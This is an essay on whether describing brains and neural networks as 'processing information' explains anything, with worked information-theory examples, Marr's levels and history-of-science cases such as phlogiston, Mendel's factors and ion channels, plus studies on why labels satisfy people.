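# Does "It Processes Information" Explain Anything? Judging Computational Descriptions of Brains and AI Systems

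## What "information processing" means in brains and neural networks

Information processing is the standard vocabulary for describing what minds, brains and artificial neural networks do. Psychologists and neuroscientists say that an organism's senses take in information, and that its brain encodes it, stores it and uses it to control behaviour. AI researchers use much the same verbs for networks that run on computers. A typical claim is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, processes spatial information. *Space in the brain* (Hartley, Lever and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on navigation, describes a brain rhythm that seems to play a part in "the representation and processing of spatial information".

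Suppose someone asks how a rat finds its way back to yesterday's food and is told that the hippocampus processes spatial information. That may well be true, and it identifies a part of the brain involved, but it doesn't explain how the rat does it. "Processes" covers anything that brain tissue might do, and "spatial information" is another name for whatever a rat needs to find its way. The answer therefore means only that something in the hippocampus does what it takes to get around. Critics compare such phrases to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once held responsible for burning. A useful name for them is placeholders, because they are used in place of an explanation but leave out how the thing is done.

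The complaint is about the sentence, not the science behind it. Hartley and colleagues go on to describe particular kinds of cell, their connections and models of how they might interact, and a reader with those details can treat the sentence as a heading. The sentence becomes a problem when no such details accompany it. To distinguish the two cases, readers need to know what "information" and "processing" mean, and people use these words in several different ways.

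### Where the words came from

Put simply, according to Figdor's *The Rise of Cognitive Science in the 20th Century*, Alan Turing supplied the "processing" and Claude Shannon the "information". In 1936 Turing showed that a machine could solve any problem that has a step-by-step solution by running very simple operations in the right order: read a square on a tape, write or erase a symbol, move along. Shannon's 1948 theory of communication dealt with getting a message intact through a noisy channel, and it measured information by how much a message reduces uncertainty about which possible message the source picked.

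Psychologists adopted Shannon's information theory early. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* describes how George Miller applied it to data from his 1946 dissertation and found that speech was easiest to understand through noise when it was redundant, so that few bits were enough to identify the right message. Within a decade, the computer had begun to replace the telephone line as the model of the mind. On 11 September 1956, a day Miller later called the birthday of cognitive science, he argued at a symposium at MIT that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory but can get around the limit by recoding. For example, the digits 149217761860 are too many to hold separately, but they can be remembered as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1860. At the same meeting, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that found proofs in logic.

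Psychologists kept the word "information" when the model changed, but they used it differently. It had meant a statistical quantity, and in Abrahamsen and Bechtel's account it came to mean mental content that is held in something like a computer's memory and manipulated by something like a program. In *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition* (1986), the psychologists Palmer and Kimchi, describing their own school, say that they don't use the word to mean Shannon's measure and suspect that no other theorist of the school does either. They admit that they have no clear definition to offer instead and that this is embarrassing.

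Thirty years earlier, Shannon (1956) had raised a similar concern in *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial. He warned that information theory's popularity had run ahead of its achievements and that "a few exciting words" would not solve everyone's problems. Its central results had a very specific aim, he wrote, which was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some of the results there were already promising, but establishing an application was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". For example, a claim that people sometimes behave like ideal decoders would have to be tested by experiment.

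The early computer modellers did more than translate words. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw claimed in 1958 that their theory dissolved the mystery of problem solving, because it showed that simple processes in the right order were enough. Figdor thinks "dissolves" may be too strong, but a program that proves theorems does have all its steps written out. Palmer and Kimchi make spelling out the steps part of the approach. One of their five core assumptions is that any complex informational event breaks down into simpler, ordered events, which break down in turn. By that standard, "the hippocampus processes spatial information" names a complex event without specifying the simpler ones that make it up. Critics of such descriptions can therefore draw most of their case from the defenders' own account of their method.

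### Smoke, spots and bus bells

The philosophers Piccinini and Scarantino give the most useful classification of the uses of "information" in *Computation vs. Information Processing*. They separate Shannon information from two kinds of information that are about something.

Shannon information depends only on the probabilities of signals, not on what they stand for or whether they stand for anything. The nonsense string "2#r %h@" carries more Shannon information than the word "avocado" if it is less expected.

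Smoke carries natural information about fire. The two go together because of how the world works, as do measles and a certain kind of spots. Piccinini and Scarantino follow the view that natural information depends on a lawful correlation, and they hold that it cannot be false. If there is no fire, nothing carries the natural information that there is one.

They call meaning "non-natural information." The *word* "smoke" carries this kind of information about smoke. A convention can create it without any physical link, and it can be false. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when it is half empty. Researchers often need this sense of information when they say that one thing "represents" another.

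A cell in a rat's hippocampus might fire mostly when the rat is in the north-east corner of a box. Its firing carries Shannon information about position if it makes some positions more probable than others. It carries natural information if the link is lawful and not a fluke of the recording. Whether it *means* "north-east corner" is much harder to establish. If the cell fires while the rat is in the south-west, the correlation doesn't determine whether the rat has mistaken its location or the cell has merely fired. This matters because we would like to cite such a mistake to explain why the rat then turned the wrong way.

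Piccinini and Scarantino think that neuroscientists who speak of information processing generally mean natural information, which they note is nearly everywhere because lawful correlations between physical variables are easy to find. On that reading, the sentence about the hippocampus is probably true, and the same sentence about another brain area might well be true too.

### What half a bit amounts to

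A small calculation shows what a researcher can and can't learn from measuring information. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how much one cell's firing reveals about which picture an animal is shown. The experimenter shows picture A on half the trials and picture B on the other half, and records from the cell. It fires on 90% of the A trials and 10% of the B trials.

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain a bit as, roughly, one yes-or-no question's worth of uncertainty. A fair coin that has landed out of sight leaves an observer with one bit of it, and so does the choice between A and B before anyone looks at the cell. Suppose the cell fires. The picture is now A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the uncertainty that remains is

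−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

If the cell stays silent, the odds are reversed and the remaining uncertainty is the same. Observing the cell therefore removes 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53, bits of uncertainty about the picture. This is the *mutual information* between picture and cell. It would be one full bit if the cell always fired for A and never for B, and zero if the cell fired equally often for both, however often that was.

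Swapping the cell's preferences, so that it fires on 10% of A trials and 90% of B trials, still gives 0.53 bits. So does replacing the pictures with two smells or the two arms of a maze. *An Information Taxonomy* repeats the philosopher Fred Dretske's comparison of Shannon's measure to the size of a bucket, which limits how much the bucket can hold but doesn't determine what is in it. (By a strict definition of natural information that Dretske proposed in 1981, the cell carries no information that A is there, because he required a probability of 1 and a spike raises it only to 0.9.) Timme and Lapish recommend these methods but are clear about their limits. If two neurons share 0.05 bits, we know that their activity is related to some extent, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Such an analysis can narrow the range of possible models of a circuit but does not produce one.

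In this calculation, the experimenter gains the half bit, because the experimenter knows which pictures are possible, how often each appears and how the cell responds to them. The rest of the animal's brain doesn't have this knowledge. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, call these two standpoints experimenter-as-receiver and cortex-as-receiver, and illustrate the difference with a thermostat. A temperature gauge sends current down a wire to a heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows. Another might switch between on and off each time a current comes through. A third might respond only to the precise timing of pulses, so a steady current would have no effect on it. A meter clipped to the wire measures the current in each case, but the current's effect on the room's temperature depends on the heater.

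The same could be true of the cell. Its firing rate might follow the pictures closely while the next brain area responds only to the exact timing of spikes, or to a pattern across many cells. The 0.53 bits the experimenter measured would then be of no use to the animal. De-Wit and colleagues go further, arguing that a signal without a receiver is not information. That seems too strong as a reading of the mathematics, since mutual information is well defined between any two variables, whatever happens downstream. But they don't need that claim to make their practical point, which is that the measurement alone doesn't show what the signal means to the brain, or whether it means anything.

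### Vehicles, computations and mechanisms

Philosophers distinguish between a *vehicle*, the physical state or activity pattern that supposedly carries a meaning, and its *content*, which is what the vehicle is supposed to be about, such as a place or a face. In Palmer and Kimchi's example, Paul Revere watched a church window for news of the British troops. One light meant they were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The lights were vehicles and the troops' route was their content. Coloured lights or cannon shots would have worked just as well if Revere and his partner had agreed on the code beforehand.

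A brain contains no one who could agree on a code beforehand. Palmer and Kimchi suggest that evolution and learning take the place of such an agreement, because an interpretation that leads to good results persists. This proposal about where content comes from still has to be shown to hold for each particular signal.

Piccinini and Scarantino broadly define computation as a process whose function is to manipulate vehicles, such as voltages, according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the vehicles along some dimension, not on what they are made of, so a computer could use gears instead of voltages. The vehicles also don't have to represent anything. A program can reverse the string "2#r %h@" as easily as "avocado", so a system can compute without processing information about its surroundings. Brains count as computing in this sense almost automatically, because what matters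 about nerve impulses is mainly their rate, not their chemistry. Since this conclusion follows by definition, as Piccinini and Scarantino acknowledge, it cannot explain how rats navigate.

A *mechanism* consists of parts, what they do and how they are organised, which together produce whatever we want to explain. In the thermostat, the gauge responds to temperature, the wire conducts, the heater warms the room, and the warmth acts back on the gauge. From that description, we can predict what will happen if someone cuts the wire or holds a candle under the gauge, whereas we can predict almost nothing from "the thermostat processes thermal information".

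### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr sets out the best-known scheme for organizing such descriptions. He explains it with a supermarket cash register, which one has to understand at three levels.

The most abstract of them, the *computational theory*, concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. A cash register could use Arabic numerals and the method taught in school, starting on the right and carrying. The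 level of *hardware implementation* concerns the physical system that carries out the procedure, which for addition could be transistors or a child. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard method that cannot lose.

"Representation" has a stricter sense here than in everyday research talk. Marr defines it as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. Each system makes some things easy and others hard. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary numerals whether it is a power of two, while Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. By Marr's definition, the claim that a brain area represents space is incomplete unless it also specifies the system and how it makes spatial information explicit.

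Marr cared most about the abstract level. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand the flight of birds by studying only feathers, so he would not have agreed that only descriptions of cells can explain. But "the hippocampus processes spatial information" falls short even of his most abstract level, because it does not state a function. A computational theory would specify what the hippocampus works out, such as a position from speed and heading or a route from a position and a goal, and why it works out that and not something else. Philosophers disagree about whether such a theory, which doesn't mention neurons, explains anything on its own, but the original sentence is too incomplete even to be a candidate for an explanation.

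Marr himself made this complaint about the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson had written that detecting a moving object's constant dimensions is not as difficult as it might appear, because unchanging relations in the light reaching the eye normally carry the information. Marr replied, "Yes, to be sure, but how?"

### The same words in artificial networks

AI researchers share this vocabulary with neuroscientists partly because the two fields have a common origin. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons. As Abrahamsen and Bechtel explain, each unit fired if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold. McCulloch and Pitts showed that these networks could compute any logical function.

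Modern networks still consist of similar units, though most pass on graded numbers, whereas the originals either fired or did not. For example, a unit might receive the inputs 1 and 0.5 through connections with *weights* of 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. It then applies a fixed rule, such as passing on a positive sum and replacing a negative one with zero. Here it passes on 1.5, which is the unit's *activation*. Activations change with each new input, while the weights usually stay fixed after training.

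Engineers arrange the units in *layers*, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last produces a score for each label. A language model takes in numbers that represent pieces of text and produces a probability for every possible next piece. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce errors in the output. The engineers therefore know the training procedure but not what method the finished network uses.

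In a neural network, the vehicles are activations, and researchers propose contents for them when they say that a unit, or a pattern across many units, represents "French". Suppose that half of the sentences a network receives are French and half are English, and that a unit is active for 90% of the French ones and 10% of the English ones. The unit's activity carries 0.53 bits of information about the sentence's language, the same amount as in the example of the animal's cell, and again this figure doesn't show how later layers use the information.

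Artificial networks are easier to inspect than brains. A neuroscientist can record from only a small fraction of a rat's brain cells at once, whereas anyone with full access to an artificial network can read every weight and activation, and can rerun the network with a single number changed. But even a complete wiring diagram is not enough to understand the network, as Marr's remark about feathers would lead one to expect. A list of billions of weights does not show a human reader how the network translates French, so people still use "represents" and "processes" to describe what the list does not make clear.

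### Whether brains process information at all

In *The empty brain*, a May 2016 essay in Aeon, the psychologist Robert Epstein argued that describing brains as information processors is false, which is a stronger claim than saying that the description explains little. He wrote that organisms, unlike computers, never store or process information, and that people are not born with representations, algorithms or memories and do not develop them later. In his view, the computer is only the latest in a series of metaphors for the mind, after the hydraulic humours and the telegraph. He thinks people accept it because of a bad syllogism, which holds that since computers can behave intelligently and are information processors, everything that can behave intelligently is an information processor. To demonstrate his view, he describes a student who has seen thousands of dollar bills but produces a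 very poor likeness when he asks her to draw one from memory.

The syllogism is as bad as Epstein says, but the founders of the field had better arguments. Miller based his on what people can and cannot remember. The drawing shows that the student's memory of the bill was sparse, not that she had kept nothing. Epstein concedes that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain in a way that helped her draw one.

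In July 2016, Nautilus published a reply by Brian Gallagher, *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information*, which reported the objections of David Krakauer, a complexity theorist at the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer accused Epstein of confusing mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. He said that information in the technical sense is a reduction of uncertainty, and that brains reduce uncertainty all the time as they turn light and vibrations into sights and sounds. Measuring this reduction has helped engineers build cochlear implants and robotic limbs that people control with their brains.

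This reply works against Epstein, at least for Shannon information. If activity in the auditory nerve reduces uncertainty about sounds, it carries information about them, and Epstein's example of drawing a dollar bill doesn't show otherwise. (Krakauer's further remark that information is the negative of thermodynamic entropy is loose, because Shannon's measure applies to the probabilities of messages and needs no thermodynamics.) But the reply defends the sentence only in its weakest sense. Someone who calls "processes spatial information" a placeholder already accepts that the hippocampus processes information in that sense. Their objection is that the phrase doesn't explain how the rat finds its way home.

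Epstein's best example is how a baseball fielder catches a ball. He prefers an account that Michael McBeath and colleagues published in 1995, in which the fielder simply keeps moving so that the ball holds a constant visual relationship to home plate and the surrounding scenery. The alternative is that the fielder estimates the force and angle of the hit, predicts the ball's path and runs to where it will land. Epstein calls the account he prefers completely free of computations. Marr would surely have answered, as he answered Gibson, that detecting a constant relationship is itself an information-processing problem. The account is good whether or not we call it computational, because it states what the fielder keeps track of and how he responds, so an experimenter could test whether real fielders run that way.

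Objections to the whole vocabulary continue. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, rejects the picture of the brain as a machine because a machine is something made by someone for a purpose, and finds it ironic that a science which set out to expel God from the study of the mind kept this picture. But dropping the vocabulary does not by itself produce a better explanation, as Epstein's own alternative shows. He writes that when someone has learned a song, nothing has been stored; the brain has "changed in an orderly way" that allows the person to sing it. The brain no doubt has changed, but Epstein adds that no one has the slightest idea how. "Orderly change" therefore replaces "stored information" without explaining how anyone manages to sing the song.

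## Recognising a word that stands in for an explanation

Eighteenth-century chemists wanted to know what flame is and why burning turns wood into ash. They answered both questions with phlogiston, a substance they believed combustible things contain and release as they burn. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Causality* describes what they used it to explain. Flame, they said, was phlogiston escaping from the wood, and ash was what remained. Charcoal left little residue because it was almost pure phlogiston. A flame in a closed container went out because the air had become saturated with phlogiston.

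Yudkowsky, who is best known for his warnings about AI, objects that although phlogiston gave chemists one cause for many observations, they fitted it to each observation afterwards. They watched a flame die in a closed container and only then concluded that the air must have been saturated with phlogiston. In his view, they could have explained any other result just as easily, so nobody could have used the theory to rule out any result.

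### Using the same evidence twice

Yudkowsky thinks the chemists made a bookkeeping error, and illustrates it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A soldier in a line sees one man in front of him and one behind, so he counts three, including himself. He asks the man behind how many soldiers he sees, hears "three" and concludes that there are six, having counted some of them twice. To get the right number, the soldiers should pass two separate counts along the line, one of the men ahead and one of the men behind, and add them only at the end.

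The same evidence shouldn't be counted twice. If a chemist takes the heat and light of a fire as a reason to believe in phlogiston, he can't also count them as a successful prediction of phlogiston theory.

Suppose that two theories about a covered candle start out equally likely. On the strict theory, the candle has a 90% chance of going out. The loose theory fits either result, so we should assign no more than 50% to each. If the candle goes out, the probability of the strict theory rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. Now suppose that a chemist works out afterwards how the loose theory could account for the result, and treats it as if it had predicted that result with certainty. The probability of the strict theory is then only 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 0.47, and the loose theory comes out ahead because it can be made to fit any result. If the candle had kept burning, the same mistake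 would have given the loose theory an even larger lead.

The word "processes" can easily stand in for an explanation in "the hippocampus processes spatial information". An observer sees a rat go straight back to its food, takes this as a sign that the rat's brain processes spatial information, and then cites that processing to explain the rat's success. If the rat had got lost, the observer could have said that its brain processed the information badly.

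The simplest example of the fault comes from a comedy, Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673). An examiner asks a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to dull the senses, and a chorus of doctors applauds. His answer only restates that opium makes people sleep, whereas phlogiston theory at least connected ash with charcoal and candles.

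Even this answer has some content. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) point out in *The explanatory effect of a label* that the medieval scholars Molière was mocking used such terms for real powers inside a thing. Someone who attributes sleep to a virtue in the opium is denying that the doctor's manner or the patient's expectations caused it, and an experimenter could test this by hiding opium in a patient's soup. Chemists later extracted morphine from opium, so the cause was inside it. But the candidate's answer doesn't help anyone find that cause, and the doctors applaud as if the explanation were complete.

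### Filler terms

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver lists words that neuroscientists use as what he calls filler terms: "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". A researcher who uses one indicates that some activity takes place in a mechanism, but not which activity.

Craver considers filler terms harmless when everyone knows that they mark work still to be done, or when a researcher could replace them on request with something the science already understands, as a biologist could with "coding" in DNA. They become barriers to progress when people forget that a word like "encode" stands for a process nobody knows, and are left with only "an illusion of understanding". To tell whether a filler term is harmless, a reader has to look for what the author could put in its place.

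The psychologist Bernhard Hommel argues in *Pseudo-mechanistic explanations in psychology and cognitive neuroscience* (2019) that researchers in his field often have no explanation behind the word they use. They sort an observation into a category and then treat the sorting as the explanation. Hommel follows Kurt Lewin, who complained of this habit in 1931 and called it Aristotelian. Lewin's alternative, which he named after Galileo, was to start from one well-understood mechanism and derive as many observations from it as possible, including the differences between individuals that other researchers average away.

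One of Hommel's examples is salience. People often say that a red coat catches the eye in a crowd of grey ones because it is salient. If salience means the power to attract attention, this explanation is circular, because it only repeats that the coat attracts attention. A researcher could avoid the circularity by defining salience independently of its effect, for example by measuring how much an object's colour and brightness differ from those of its surroundings. It would then be a discovery that salient things attract attention, and it might not always be true. Someone searching the crowd for a friend's grey hat might pass over the red coat. We would still not know how the brain turns a colour difference into an eye movement.

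Hommel's complaint about the "response selection stage" is harder to assess. When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, their second response is delayed, and the delay is longer when the signals are closer together. Many psychologists divide each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. They attribute the delay to the selection stage, which they think can handle only one task at a time.

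They test this by lengthening one stage of the second task at a time. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, selecting takes 150 and carrying out the response takes 100, so a person doing one task responds after 350. The second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but selection is busy with the first task until 250, so the second task has to wait. The second response comes at 500, which is 450 after its signal. If the experimenter dims the second signal so that perceiving it takes 50 milliseconds longer, the person perceives it by 200 and still responds at 500, because the slower perception only shortens the wait. If the experimenter instead makes the second response harder to select, so that selection takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response comes 50 milliseconds later.

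So the term does more than "dormitive virtue" does, because it can be tested. If dimming the second signal always delayed the response by the full amount, the bottleneck could not be where these psychologists put it. Hommel gives them too little credit for this, but he is right that they stopped early. By his account, the main result of hundreds of studies using this method is that selecting responses suffers when people have to do it too often in a short time, which C. W. Telford had already suggested in 1931. These studies don't explain *why* a person can perceive two signals at once but can't select two responses at once. Hommel suggests that when two action plans are active together, the brain has to keep their parts from getting mixed up and carry out the plans in the right order. Both jobs, in his view, need information from almost every part of the system that is busy with the tasks.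 A theory along these lines would describe what happens inside the stage, which the existing method only places in a sequence.

Brain areas can stand in for an explanation just as stages can. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and many people have taken them to explain how humans imitate each other. Hommel replies that, because people can imitate, anyone who believes that minds depend on brains already expects to find neurons that link seeing with doing. In his view, finding them was a great achievement and showed where the link is. But researchers still don't know how the sight of an unfamiliar dance step leads to the right muscle movements in someone who has never made them. By his standard, a theory can be fully mechanistic without mentioning brain cells, as long as it specifies both the components and the processes that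 work on them.

### Nouns that take over the explaining

*The Mind in the Wheel*, from the pseudonymous science blog Slime Mold Time Mold, makes the most sweeping version of the charge that a word is standing in for an explanation. It imagines a mechanic who inspects a car that won't start and diagnoses "broken-downness". Any driver would find another mechanic. Yet people accept the same kind of answer from a doctor who says their bad breath is due to halitosis, which just means bad breath. Three patients might have it because one never brushes his teeth, another has cancer and the third has a piece of rotting fish up his nose. They need different treatments, and the word "halitosis" doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

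Such answers, the bloggers write, "just push the explanatory burden on an abstract noun". They want scientists to propose entities and the rules by which these interact, as a good mechanic does when she says that the spark plugs are worn out and can't make the pistons move. They think neuroscience is especially deceptive because its nouns sound concrete. "Not enough dopamine" resembles "not enough gasoline", but behind the second answer there is a story about fuel pumps and pistons that any mechanic can tell. (The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about AI researchers who gave their programs names like "understand".)

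A word can fail to explain something even if it names a concrete thing. *What Makes a Mature Science*, by Slime Mold Time Mold, gives the example of Philo of Byzantium, who explained combustion in the third century BC by the action of fire atoms. Nothing in particular followed from these atoms, so any other invented entity would have explained combustion equally well. The article also gives an example from modern psychology: "People place greater importance on more recent events because of the recency bias."

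The bloggers exaggerate when they call abstractions such as "depression" basically useless for solving problems, since they admit a few paragraphs later that grouping patients by their symptoms can somewhat improve treatment. A category can be useful for deciding what to do next even if it explains nothing, but it is a mistake to then cite it as a cause.

### Being fair to phlogiston

Comparing "information processing" to phlogiston in some ways understates the merits of phlogiston theory. As one commenter on *Fake Causality* pointed out, the theory made a prediction that could fail, and chemists abandoned it for that reason. Phlogiston was supposed to be a substance with weight, so anything that lost it should have become lighter. Wood does get lighter when it burns, but metals get heavier because they take up oxygen from the air. Some defenders replied that phlogiston must have negative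 weight, which is the sort of afterthought Yudkowsky complains about. But they needed that reply only because their theory had ruled out the weight gain, whereas no weighing experiment could have contradicted the dormitive virtue.

The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* that chemists also lost something when they dropped phlogiston. Its supporters believed that it could pass from one material to another, so they classed the rusting of metals with burning and saw smelting as the reverse process, in which charcoal gives its phlogiston to an ore and turns it into metal. They were right to group these processes, which chemists now call oxidation and reduction and describe as a transfer of electrons. In 1926 the chemist Gilbert Lewis wrote that the phlogiston theorists had been essentially right about the mechanism and had merely lacked the word "electron". Fifty years earlier,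 William Odling had thought that by phlogiston they really meant the potential energy a fuel loses when it burns. Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry carefully tracked the weight of every ingredient but took no account of this energy.

Odling and Lewis identified phlogiston with different things, which suggests that the theory's value came mostly from the behaviours it grouped together, not from the substance itself. The chemists had noticed a real pattern in how materials behave, but they described it using a substance that doesn't exist. Lavoisier's followers rejected the pattern along with the substance. Neuroscientists could avoid repeating this mistake. If "spatial information" turns out to be a bad way to talk about the hippocampus, its cells will still fire when an animal is in particular places, and that will still need explaining.

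Lavoisier also proposed a substance that doesn't exist. He suggested that heat is a fluid, caloric, whose tiny particles get between the particles of other things and push them apart, while a force of attraction pulls them together. He didn't much mind whether caloric was real. Slime Mold Time Mold admire the proposal because it is specific. If heat pushes particles apart, warm things should expand, and with enough heat they should melt and then boil. The proposal is also specific enough to conflict with some facts, such as that water just above freezing shrinks as it warms. In the nineteenth century the physicist Rudolf Clausius discarded caloric but kept the main theorem about heat engines that Sadi Carnot had reached with its help.

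Yudkowsky and the bloggers seem to disagree about how to test a theory. Yudkowsky insists that a theory has to predict tomorrow's observations, not yesterday's, while the bloggers think a theory of heat should account for melting ice before anyone expects it to predict something new. In the example of the two candle theories, the comparison depended on how probable each theory made the result *before* anyone adjusted the theory. The bloggers are therefore right that an old fact can count in a theory's favour, if it follows from the theory's rules as they stand. But Yudkowsky has good reason to prefer new facts, because people are bad at noticing when they have adjusted a theory, and nobody can adjust one to fit a result they haven't seen yet.

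### Placeholders that led to mechanisms

Some good scientific terms began as placeholders. When Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants in the mid-1800s, he explained the results by "factors" that he couldn't see. He didn't say what they were made of or how they worked, but he did say how they behave. A plant has two factors for seed shape and passes on one of them, at random, to each of its offspring. A seed with at least one factor for roundness is round.

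Suppose a hybrid plant has one round factor, R, and one wrinkled factor, r. A cross between two such hybrids produces the combinations RR, Rr, rR and rr equally often, so three seeds in four should be round. Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He might have fitted the rule to these data, but it also implies a difference that isn't visible in the seeds. A third of the round ones should be RR and grow into plants that produce only round seeds when they pollinate themselves. The other two thirds should be hybrids and grow into plants that produce both kinds. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 had only round seeds and 372 had both kinds, very close to one third and two thirds.

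The word "factor" is no more informative than "virtue", but Mendel also said that factors come in pairs and that only one of each pair goes into a sperm or egg cell. This told later biologists what to look for in the cell, and they found that chromosomes behave this way. Darwin treated heredity as a black box too. When he later tried to explain how it worked, he got it wrong, but this didn't undermine his theory of evolution, which needed only that offspring vary and resemble their parents.

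Craver tells a similar story about the word "channel". In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve. They knew that the pulse depends on the nerve's membrane briefly letting sodium and potassium through, and their equations described very accurately how the membrane's permeability changes over time. But they didn't know how the membrane lets them through, and they warned that equations of a very different form would probably have worked just as well. During the 1960s some biophysicists began to say that the sodium and potassium go through channels. At the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would object and ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it implied nothing about the mechanism.

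This reminded everyone that "channel" was a filler term, but the people who made progress said specifically what a channel was. Bertil Hille and others proposed that channels are water-filled pores made of protein, that sodium and potassium have separate ones, that gates open and close them, and that certain drugs work by plugging them. Any of these proposals could have been wrong. Biochemists have since isolated the proteins and learned a lot about how they open and close.

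These cases suggest three checks for a paper that explains something by saying that a brain area "encodes" or "represents" something. It is a good sign if researchers can detect the supposed cause independently of the effect they want to explain, as they could if they measured salience by colour differences. A placeholder should also rule out some results and have consequences for cases other than the one that prompted it. Mendel's factors had consequences for the next generation of peas, and phlogiston had consequences for smelting, but broken-downness has none.

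It also matters whether researchers replace the word with details over the years, as biophysicists did with "channel" over two decades. If researchers have spent as long sorting more and more observations under a term and are no closer to saying how the thing works, as Hommel believes of response selection, they have probably begun to mistake the term for the answer. None of these signs depends on whether the thing named exists, since caloric does well on most of them even though it doesn't exist. "The hippocampus processes spatial information" does badly until someone adds a more specific claim. For example, if a rat works out its position from its speed and heading, its errors should build up the longer it walks in the dark.

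### Why labels satisfy people

Psychologists have tested whether real people react as Molière's doctors did. Giffin and colleagues ran three online experiments, each with 160 adults in the United States. In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should have it. Some participants read that he did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read the same explanation with a name the researchers had made up: he has Depathapy, a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Participants rated how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.40 without the name and 4.40 with it.

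In the second experiment, the researchers called Randy's problem a "condition" instead of a tendency. This made little difference, and the explanation still scored higher with the name (4.39) than without it (3.58). In the third, they stated that the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer had a significant effect. (The paper's table lists 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without, but its statistical tests imply about 4.3 without, so 3.74 is probably a misprint.) Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists, so the name adds nothing once they have read that there is a cause. This habit is reasonable, because people who name things have often found out something about them, but it also makes us easy to fool.

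In *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), Aslanov and colleagues, a Russian team, repeated the first experiment with 314 people, most of them students. They again found that the name made the explanation more satisfying, though the effect was less than half the size of the original. They did not find that it made people more likely to believe in a common cause, which casts some doubt on Giffin and colleagues' interpretation. They suggest instead that a medical-sounding name leads people to classify the behaviour as an illness and apply what they already know about illnesses. In a second study, 133 students answered the questions a week after reading the story. Many had forgotten the word "Depathapy" but wrote "disease" or "kleptomania" in its place. The team reports that the label's effect lasted the week, but they found a significant difference only for some judgements, such as how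 much the person deserves blame, and not for satisfaction with the explanation.

People also care whether others use the label. In 2018 Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported four experiments in which participants preferred explanations whose labels were in common use, even when the community that used the label knew nothing more about the thing than its name. In the last two experiments, most participants could not report that this had influenced them. A follow-up paper, *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, found the same preference for completely circular diagnoses among both mental health professionals and laypeople. In a vignette from this line of research, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has certain symptoms and learns that it is "because she has favoniphobia", a condition about which nothing else is known. Molnar and Sloman's *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in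 Political Communities* reported four further experiments, in which American partisans judged a circular explanation more informative when they thought a political community used its label.

Neuroscience seems to have a similar effect on explanations of behaviour. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with circular explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it. A circular explanation of this is that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. Some participants read a version that also mentioned "frontal lobe brain circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge". According to Giffin and colleagues, novices, but not experts, found the explanation more satisfying when it mentioned the brain circuitry.

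Jarrett (2015), in *Psychology students are seduced by superfluous neuroscience*, points out that the extra words may simply have made the circularity harder to notice. He reports four later studies in which Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the irrelevant neuroscience at the end. American psychology students still gave higher ratings to explanations that included it, whether the explanations were sound or circular, and students with better analytical skills were just as susceptible. Irrelevant social science, chemistry, genetics, physics and mathematics did not have this effect, so it isn't just a matter of length or of including any hard science. Adding pictures of brains did not raise the ratings further. Another well-known paper from 2008 had found that such pictures make claims more convincing, but others have failed to replicate that result.

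Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think that students regard the brain as the engine of the mind and so expect to find the real explanation there. Their own data don't support this idea well, because students who believed the mind is separate from the brain were equally impressed.

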